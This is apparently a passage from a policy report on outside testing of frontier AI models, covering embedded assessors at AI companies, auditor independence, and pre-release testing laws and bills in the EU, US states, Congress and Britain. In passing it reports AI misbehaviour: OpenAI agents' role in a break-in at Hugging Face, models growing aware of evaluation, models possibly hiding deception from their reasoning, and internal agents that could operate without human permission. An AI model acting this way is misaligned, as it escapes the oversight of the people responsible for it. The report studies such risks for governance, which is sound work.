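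Companies and testers would need to agree on the notice before testing starts, so that neither could block it after seeing the result. They would also need to record each removal. The October index is a usable model for these records. For every document the government refused to release, it lists a description, a date and the legal ground for withholding it.

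## Independent assessors working inside the companies

Even a complete public notice about a test would describe only the model, but much of the danger depends on how the company uses the model internally. Some researchers therefore want embedded assessments, in which independent assessors work inside a company with nearly the same access as employees.

### What a tester outside the company cannot see

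Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, make the fullest case for placing independent assessors inside companies. They focus mainly on companies' use of their own models. To judge whether this use is safe, an assessor has to know which systems the models can reach, what software monitors them, and how soon anyone reads its warnings. A company could build a copy of its systems for outsiders to test remotely, but they would struggle to confirm that the copy matched the original, which the company's engineers change all the time.

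It is also hard to judge a model's training from the finished model. During one training run of OpenAI's o3, the rate at which the model wrote about being evaluated rose from 2% to over 20%. A tester with only the last version might notice the high rate but could not tell that training had raised it. Apollo Research argues that a model could even develop a tendency to deceive midway through training and then learn to keep it out of its written reasoning. An assessor would need earlier checkpoints or the training records to find it.

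Employees also know things that nobody has written down. METR's first embedded assessment, at Anthropic, found gaps in the company's internal monitoring, one of them "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of its infrastructure.

On-site testing can also be safer for the company. Assessors can use company laptops in a locked room, so they don't need remote-access passwords that thieves could steal. But they also overhear conversations and see systems unrelated to their work. Companies can reduce that risk with escorts and a waiting period before an assessor may join a competitor.

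The legal risk is harder to reduce. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could demand an assessor's findings too. Volunteering for an assessment therefore exposes a company to a risk that its rivals can avoid by refusing. Charnock and colleagues think companies will mostly have to accept the risk, because an assessment that could never uncover anything embarrassing would be pointless.

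### Seven choices about how to do it

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a company and its assessors should settle before they start.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; limits on what those agents can reach; whether models behave as intended | All three, as a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Using the company's systems; talking to staff; reading records | All three, with the access of comparable employees and a stated reason for any refusal |
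| How long do they stay? | A fixed period; until the work is finished; continuously | Continuously |
| When do they come? | When invited; on a schedule; after set events; unannounced | Always present, with special investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; the fact of the review; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
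| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular; a senior employee; the board; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board |

A company that decides when to invite assessors can wait until it expects good results. Permanent assessors would make this harder, and they could check whether a fix still worked a month later. But they might grow too friendly with the people they assess, so Charnock et al. suggest that the assessors' colleagues based elsewhere review the findings.

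American law already puts permanent inspectors in slaughterhouses, nuclear plants and the largest banks. Those inspectors work for the government and are backed by its legal powers. An independent assessor at an AI company might have the same access to offices and files as a bank examiner, but could only report what it found.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that the assessors control the text of their published findings. The company could remove only narrowly defined sensitive material, and the assessors would state whether the removals affect their conclusions. The company would also publish a response, with reasons for rejecting any recommendation. An alternative is an exit clause, which would let a company block the findings as long as the public learned that a review had taken place. This might persuade more companies to take part, but it would let them suppress the worst results.

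Their proposals for escalation are more cautious. They want unresolved dangers to be reported to a government body eventually, but recognise that this will be hard to arrange while companies take part voluntarily. Under their starting plan, a serious warning could therefore go no higher than the board of the company it concerns.

### What METR has tried

In METR's first embedded assessment, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. Someone at Anthropic had suggested the exercise. The company acted quickly on some serious findings, but METR's public account describes no formal procedure for what would have happened if the company had refused.

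METR included some of that work in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a broader review of whether companies' internal agents could start operating without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation hard to shut down. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Meta gave METR, a nonprofit, access for the review, but that June it still had no agreement to share new models with the US government's CAISI.

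Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their full written reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR then wrote each company a private report. The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. This was an improvement on some earlier arrangements that required METR to submit its reports for approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits.

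Each company could still withdraw without the public finding out, at any time before it approved the use of its private information. There is no evidence that any did, but readers could not tell if a fifth company had joined, disliked what METR found and left.

METR stated publicly that, except where its report noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. This is useful, but it relies on METR's own judgement of what was important. METR also admitted, as few auditors do, that the need to maintain good relationships with the companies had affected its decisions. It had set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, and had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

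In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated how OpenAI's agents had behaved during the break-in at Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days on site but needed six. They could not query the model involved, and the scope they had agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the work and its terms.

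The latest assessment at Anthropic went deeper but gave readers less of the evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

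Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR freely shared its main conclusions about risk, but that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

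Anthropic's reason is serious, especially for people who think AI is already advancing too fast. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together. Outsiders can more easily accept a summary when the evidence points one way, but when it is ambiguous, they need to see it to judge whether METR interpreted it sensibly.

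### The commitments of September 2026

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that every leading AI company give outside assessors "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether it kept its safety promises. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access too, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

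Since then, Anthropic has announced more than OpenAI has. In October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic said that it had started giving a METR team this access and that METR would publish its results. It was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. METR's staff had arrived in August, so the access grew partly out of work that was already under way when Amodei made his promise. The review of OpenAI's agent monitoring that METR published in October examined the system as it was in July, so it does not show how Altman's commitment works in practice.

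The Accenture arrangement is much larger. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes attacking models, studying their behaviour and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1bn over five years in building the capacity to do this. Their combined investment would average at least $400m a year, more than four times UK AISI's budget, although "capacity" could include much besides assessments of Anthropic.

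Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded assessors may see or how they should report it. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company also said the money should come from pooled or government funds, but that it would pay Accenture directly because neither exists yet.

Kalkar and colleagues write that tensions over publishing findings threaten the independence of the new embedded evaluations. Amodei proposed letting companies redact material that is legally privileged, confidential to someone else, or sensitive for security or commercial reasons, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Anthropic had a broader right in METR's autumn assessment, where it could redact anything non-public.

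Anthropic could probably have removed the same evidence under Amodei's narrower proposed rule, because information that could speed up a competitor is commercially sensitive almost by definition. A rule would protect readers better if it required a company to show why each removal was necessary, perhaps to a third party who had seen the original.

### How much assurance an audit can give

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, has proposed a scale for describing how much confidence an audit deserves. Brundage and 47 co-authors set out four "AI Assurance Levels" in January 2026:

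1. a time-limited audit of particular systems, which still relies heavily on what the company provides;
2. a longer audit with deeper access, which also examines how the company is run and takes less on trust;
3. continuing scrutiny that gives high confidence in the company's main claims;
4. continuous verification strong enough to hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

They recommended the first level as a baseline for all developers of leading models, and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The upper two levels depend on methods that are not yet fully developed. These levels describe how far people can rely on an audit's conclusion, whereas the access levels AL1 to AL3 describe only what a tester receives.

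METR's autumn work at Anthropic probably falls somewhere between the first and second levels. It lasted eleven weeks and drew on interviews and internal data, but concentrated on one question. Nothing published suggests that METR could have caught a determined attempt to mislead it. An Accenture team's work could still be at the first level after five years if the team saw only what Anthropic chose to show it.

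Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic objection to the terms "verifying" and "auditing". An accountant checks specific claims by settled methods, but AI companies rarely make structured claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and nobody has an accepted way of measuring that risk. Ajeya Cotra took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI, though she was writing for herself. She argues that people cannot develop standards for assessing this risk if they have to rely on opaque judgement, so heavy redaction does harm even when the assessor is honest and competent.

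### Who chooses, who pays and who can end the work

The table compares the two main assessors at Anthropic with UK AISI.

| | METR | Accenture | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the assessor | Anthropic | Anthropic | The British government |
| Who pays | METR takes no payment from Anthropic but receives free tokens | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | Taxpayers |
| Who can end access | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company; the White House has also interfered |
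| Other ties | Friendships with AI company staff; shared office space | Sells and uses Anthropic's products | The government works with AI companies on other matters |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors, that it has too few staff, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

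METR's record is better than this suggests. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Among other things, it objected to how Anthropic had used a small staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access that summer. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An assessor concerned only with keeping its access would probably have kept quiet about both the inadequate support and the threshold.

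Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because it would apply to any assessor Anthropic picked, even one whose staff had no friends at the company. Amodei made his commitment unilaterally, and Anthropic could presumably withdraw it in the same way.

Accenture has a different problem, its commercial ties to Anthropic. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding product. With annual revenue of around $70bn, it doesn't need Anthropic's fees, but a damning report on Claude would hurt a product that its consultants recommend to clients. Charnock and colleagues think an assessor should avoid significant commercial ties to the company it assesses, and this arrangement is hard to reconcile with that advice.

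AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, although it accepts credits for using their models. Brundage has suggested two ways to pay for audits on a larger scale. The industry could pool its money, or each company could pay for its own audit without choosing the auditor. Under the second plan, a public body might assign METR to one company and Accenture to another, and neither auditor would lose its next contract for writing a harsh report. The plan would still need a rule preventing companies from rejecting their assigned auditors.

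No payment scheme will quickly produce more qualified assessors. METR's autumn assessment took about 27 person-weeks, and METR took part in all the early embedded assessments. A regulator could tell banks to change auditors every few years because there are other auditors to hire, but a similar rule in AI might leave a company with no competent replacements. Barring everyone who has worked for a leading developer would make the shortage worse, so Charnock and colleagues recommend disclosing and managing most conflicts of interest instead.

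### What governments can add

Government testers can use their classified knowledge of weapons and hacking to recognise a dangerous answer that METR's staff might think harmless. If the testing agreement allows it, they can also warn a power company or an allied government without first asking the AI company which details they may disclose.

Embedded assessors can follow a model from training into internal use, read the records and ask an engineer why an alert went unanswered. They don't have to wait for a launch, so they can examine a model that the company never intends to sell. In the United States they can also publish more than government testers can, since officials have stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of American models.

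The two kinds of work already overlap. UK AISI has attacked some companies' internal monitoring systems, and METR lists the institute as a partner. Governments could also put their own staff inside the companies, as bank regulators do, if the companies agreed or a law required it.

They would then need to keep their secret questions from the company, perhaps with a secure enclave. In August 2026 AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside such an enclave, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private questions. The model was small enough to run on one chip, AVERI could not inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped confirm that the enclave was genuine. A government with classified questions would probably want someone other than the company under test to confirm that.

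## What laws and bills require before a release

Outside testers from governments, nonprofits and consulting firms have mostly depended on companies' consent. Legislators have begun to limit companies' freedom to refuse. The European Union expects most leading developers to have outsiders test their riskiest models before release, and Illinois will require yearly outside audits from 2028. But no AI law in the EU or the United States requires a company to give a model to a government institute before release or to get anyone's approval to release it.

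### Four laws compared

The EU's AI Act sets general duties for developers, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can meet them. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits under the Illinois law start a year later.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
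|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations with over $500m in yearly revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Must an outsider test the model? | Usually, if the developer signed the code | No, but the developer must disclose any outsider's part | As in California | No, but an outsider must audit compliance |
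| Before or after release? | Before, with some access for outsiders afterwards | Disclosure by launch day | Disclosure by launch day | Audit once a year, whatever the launch dates |
| With what access? | Adequate access, information and time | None required | None required | Access for the auditor, to check compliance |
| Who sees the result? | The EU's AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | The public, in the company's own report | As in California | The public and two state offices, with redactions |
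| Can anyone stop the release? | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model, but a release needs no approval | No; fines of up to $1m per violation | No; fines of up to $1m, then $3m | No; fines of up to $1m, then $3m |

### Outside testing under the EU code

The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the weights. It lets developers do the testing themselves, but signatories to the code of practice promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model as well. Signatories must also give these evaluators adequate access, information and time, as AVERI notes in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. The evaluators could come from a government institute or a private firm.

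The code exempts a company from using outside evaluators if, for the risk in question, its model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the full process. A company is also exempt if it searched early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

The company initially decides whether an exception applies, and it will be tempted to claim the similarity exception for a version 5.1 that it considers a small improvement on version 5. The other exception could excuse many launches even when companies claim it honestly, because there are so few qualified evaluators.

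Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, how it does so.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. No other body covered here has such broad powers under an AI law, but the Commission's powers are designed mainly for models already on the market. A signatory sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release and does not have to wait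 for a reply. There seems to be no public case of the Commission restricting a leading model.

### Disclosure in California and New York

In California, a large developer must publish a report by the day it launches a new frontier model. The report must include a summary of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, although the law doesn't require their involvement.

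The law can still make a promise of outside testing enforceable, because large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If OpenAI's framework said that UK AISI would test every major model before launch, skipping a test could cost the company up to $1m. But OpenAI could change the framework if it published the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could also word the promise loosely, as it did in its Preparedness Framework.

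New York legislators passed a stricter version of the state's law in 2025, which prohibited a developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That was a standard for release, although a court would probably have had to decide afterwards what "unreasonable" meant. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 removed this prohibition. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law closely tracks California's in many respects. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York also gave up an audit requirement like the one in Illinois, after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence.

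New York kept some rules of its own. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. In May 2026 legislators introduced a bill to bring back third-party verification, and Smith Moses' *Require AI Safety Audits* (2026) lists the bill as still in committee.

### Audits in Illinois

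SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Much of the technology industry lobbied against it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act's annual audit. An independent auditor with expertise in the safety of these models checks whether the company has substantially complied with the act and examines its internal controls. The auditor must explain each departure and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the company publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

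Neither the auditor nor the AI company may have a financial interest in the other, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This might disqualify Accenture, which sells Anthropic's products, from auditing Anthropic, depending on how Illinois interprets "financial interest". An AI company can still choose and pay its auditor.

### A launch in December 2026

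Suppose an American company with $2bn in yearly revenue releases a model in the United States, the EU and Britain on 15 December 2026. Training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, and the model is far more capable than the company's last one. The company has signed the EU code.

The European rules take the most preparation. The company had two weeks to notify the Commission after learning that the model would pass the EU's threshold, so the notice was probably due months ago. The company also needs outside evaluators, because the model is much more capable than earlier ones and the company can't easily claim that it is as safe as one of them. The evaluators must start by 17 November to have the 20 business days that the code treats as appropriate. If the company had to find them through a 20-day public call, it needed to open the call by 20 October. By launch day, it sends the AI Office its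 report on the model, with any available reports from the evaluators. The office can sometimes accept an interim version and wait up to 15 business days for the full one, which might then arrive in January.

In California, the company publishes its transparency report by 15 December and mentions there the evaluators it used for Europe. It is also required to have followed its own framework.

New York and Illinois require nothing yet. If the launch slipped to 1 January, New York's rules would apply, but the first Illinois audit would still be at least a year away. Britain has no law requiring a test. The US government doesn't require one either, since Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement, but a company that refused an official request might worry about export controls.

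A company with no European customers could therefore launch this model without outside testing, as long as it disclosed this in its California report and hadn't promised such testing in its framework.

### Following a policy and being fit for release

Checking whether a company followed its own policy is different from judging whether a model should be released. Suppose a company's framework requires stronger safeguards once a model answers 80% of virology questions correctly. Its new model scores 78%, and the company releases it with the old safeguards. An Illinois auditor would check that the company ran the test, recorded the score honestly and applied its rule. If it did, the audit would find no violation. The auditor would not have to decide whether a model that scores 78% is already dangerous or whether the questions were the right ones.

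A company could also fail the audit with a harmless model if it broke its own policy, for example by giving evaluators 18 days after promising 20. A company that wants clean audits therefore has a reason to promise little. State law limits this somewhat by listing the subjects a framework must cover, but the company still chooses the thresholds.

Descriptions of the Illinois audit's scope differ slightly. Levi and colleagues write that it covers compliance with the act, while the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights writes that it covers compliance with the company's "own standards". Crowell & Moring writes that auditors will examine "model risks and mitigations". The first two descriptions are nearly equivalent, because the act mainly requires a company to follow its framework. If Crowell & Moring is right, auditors may also comment on whether the framework is good.

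Compliance audits are still worth having. Companies are most likely to skip a test or overrule their own staff in the weeks before a launch, and an auditor with access to the records can find out whether they did. People can also agree on whether a company ran a test far more easily than on how much risk is acceptable. But the Illinois audit is yearly, and a company may launch several models between audits.

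### Bills in Congress

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would require every large developer to hire a private "independent verification organization" licensed by CAISI. These bodies would check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework was adequate, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office. The draft would authorise $100m a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. It would also override state laws on model development for three years. Transformer reported that most Democrats found this provision too broad and that it left the draft with almost no chance of passing in this Congress. The sponsors have since tried to pass parts of the draft separately.

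The more modest AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's existing work into law, raise its funding to $20m and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. The House Science Committee marked it up in late June. The bill would not require companies to share their models, but it would make it harder for an administration to dismantle the centre quietly.

The sponsors of the larger draft introduced its verification rules on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two levels of outside scrutiny:

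- A large developer, with over $50m in revenue and at least $1bn in AI spending over three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its own framework.
- A very large developer, with over $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether its protections were adequate, including for models it uses only internally.

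The bill defines protection as adequate if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is close to a standard for release, but it is hard to apply. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year. If the model also speeds up medical research enough to save 1,000 lives a year, it passes when only expected deaths are compared, though many people would refuse to take that risk. The verifier would also have to estimate both the risk and the benefit.

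The bill would require verifiers to report at least every six months and to send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company couldn't soften it first. If a new model's abilities invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the verifier would have to say so within seven days. The company could launch a model without waiting for a report. It would have to respond to the verifier's recommendations within 14 days, and the verifier would then give an opinion on the response, but the company would not have to adopt the recommendations.

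If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and follow this with renewable 90-day orders. Violations would carry fines of up to $10m a day, and anyone who wilfully broke an order could face up to ten years in prison.

The bill would also stop states from enforcing laws that put "new substantive obligations" on developers in areas such as safety disclosure and outside audits. That would probably override Illinois's audit requirement and much of the California and New York laws. This override has no expiry date, unlike the one in the June draft.

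LegiScan's *US HB9925* shows the FRONTIER Act pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. There is no sign that any of these proposals has become law since. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that isn't enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

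### Anthropic's draft bill

In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the bill's main terms. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess a company and its models. The company could pay the evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the results. The evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report an imminent risk.

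Anthropic's draft AI bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1bn in damage, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. A judge in Washington would make the decision.

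The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures for harm, but under that bill the secretary would act first and the courts would review the order later. Under Anthropic's version, officials would have to persuade a judge before they could act. The FRONTIER Act also defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" risk, which could cover a model that poses a risk now even if nobody expects a disaster soon.

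A test before release seems unlikely to meet Anthropic's standard. For example, UK AISI's Zero Energy runs were not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra, as released with its safeguards on, would soon cause $1bn in damage. A company's lawyers would make this argument and might well win.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it is now. How much harder depends on whether the export controls the government used in June were lawful, which is disputed. Anthropic had an obvious interest in making officials show a judge their evidence, having been given 90 minutes to take down two models, but a company without that interest could also think they should.

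Anthropic confirmed that the draft bill was genuine and said it reflected the policy framework the company had promoted since June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised a revision after safety advocates objected. The promised revision would change the wording on state laws but not the standard for blocking a model.

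### Britain and the Paris Call

Britain's governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto binding regulation of the few companies that develop the most powerful models. By August 2026 the government still hadn't committed to a law on testing. On 8 July its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He also defended the voluntary system, noting that UK AISI already had pre-release access to the recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, eWeek reported.

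Less than two months later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first. This weakened Narayan's defence of the voluntary system, but a British law would have had its own problem, because the White House was asking companies that month to withhold early access. If Britain had required it, an American company would have had to defy one government or delay its British launch. British customers might then have waited weeks for a model already on sale elsewhere.

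International promises are weaker still. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Seoul commitments of 2024 used similar wording, so the promises had not become firmer in two and a half years.

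### Whether a release should need approval

The main argument for a mandatory gate, a rule that no company can release a leading model until someone outside the company has approved it, is that voluntary promises are weak. A company can withhold a model from testers, loosen its own framework or launch before a retest, and all three have happened since 2025. A company that waits three weeks for a tester may also lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer to wait, whereas a gate would impose the same delay on both.

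Critics of requiring approval before release worry first about how long it would take. The Food and Drug Administration aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in about ten months, while Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in about seven. A review of an AI model would therefore have to finish within weeks, and even a short delay does harm when the model could help defenders find flaws in their software. Regulators could reduce that harm by letting vetted defenders use the model during the review, much as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing.

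A government that requires approval before release also needs enough staff to review the models. If five developers each released four major versions a year and each review took 30 days, one or two reviews would be under way at any time. UK AISI could perhaps manage this, but CAISI would struggle on its present budget. An overstretched reviewer would either delay releases or approve models it had barely examined, and a careless approval might be worse than none because people would trust it.

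The sponsors of the American bills want private verifiers partly for this reason. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) calls them "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for leaving detailed technical standards out of the law, so that methods can change as models do. But private verifiers would need the same scarce experts, and a company would still choose which licensed verifier to hire. The bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a disaster involving a model they had assessed. This might draw more firms into the business, but they would have less to lose from a careless assessment, so the threat of losing their licence would have to keep them careful.

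Political misuse is the most serious objection in the United States because the events of 2026 make it easy to imagine. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would have to consult the official in charge of AI security but could overrule that official. Until a final order followed, a company could challenge a 45-day order in court only by claiming that the law or the secretary's powers under it were unconstitutional. Fable was off the market for 19 days in June. A 45-day order could have kept it off for more than twice as long without a judge reviewing the reasons.

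The bill would still have given Anthropic more protection than it had in June. The order would have had to describe the danger and any repairs that would end it, Congress would have received a copy within three days, and the company could have demanded a hearing at which the government bore the burden of proof. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials might avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. Commerce's letter in June cited foreign military intelligence services, which a court might accept as a separate ground.

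Foreign competition is a weaker argument against a short review than it first appears. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones and every American release must wait 30 days. The public versions are then five months ahead. The lead doesn't shrink by another month with each release, because the companies can develop the next model while officials review the last one. Requiring a review before companies use a model internally would slow development more, since they use their newest models to build the next ones.

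Since 2023, China has also required companies to file security assessments before they offer the public certain generative AI services, though officials are concerned largely with political content. A stronger version of the competition argument is that an American pre-release requirement could not keep dangerous abilities from spreading once a foreign company had published a model's weights. The requirement would delay the spread of those abilities by a few months at most, and defenders could use that time to fix their software.

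Governments could require testing without requiring approval, using American merger law as a model. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days, and officials who want to block the deal generally have to go to court. A similar rule for AI would guarantee testers access and time before a launch, which the FRONTIER Act does not, and would leave the final decision to a judge, as Anthropic wants. The rule would also need a standard of proof that test results could meet. Merger law prohibits deals that may substantially lessen competition, so officials don't have to wait until prices have risen or show that a rise is imminent.
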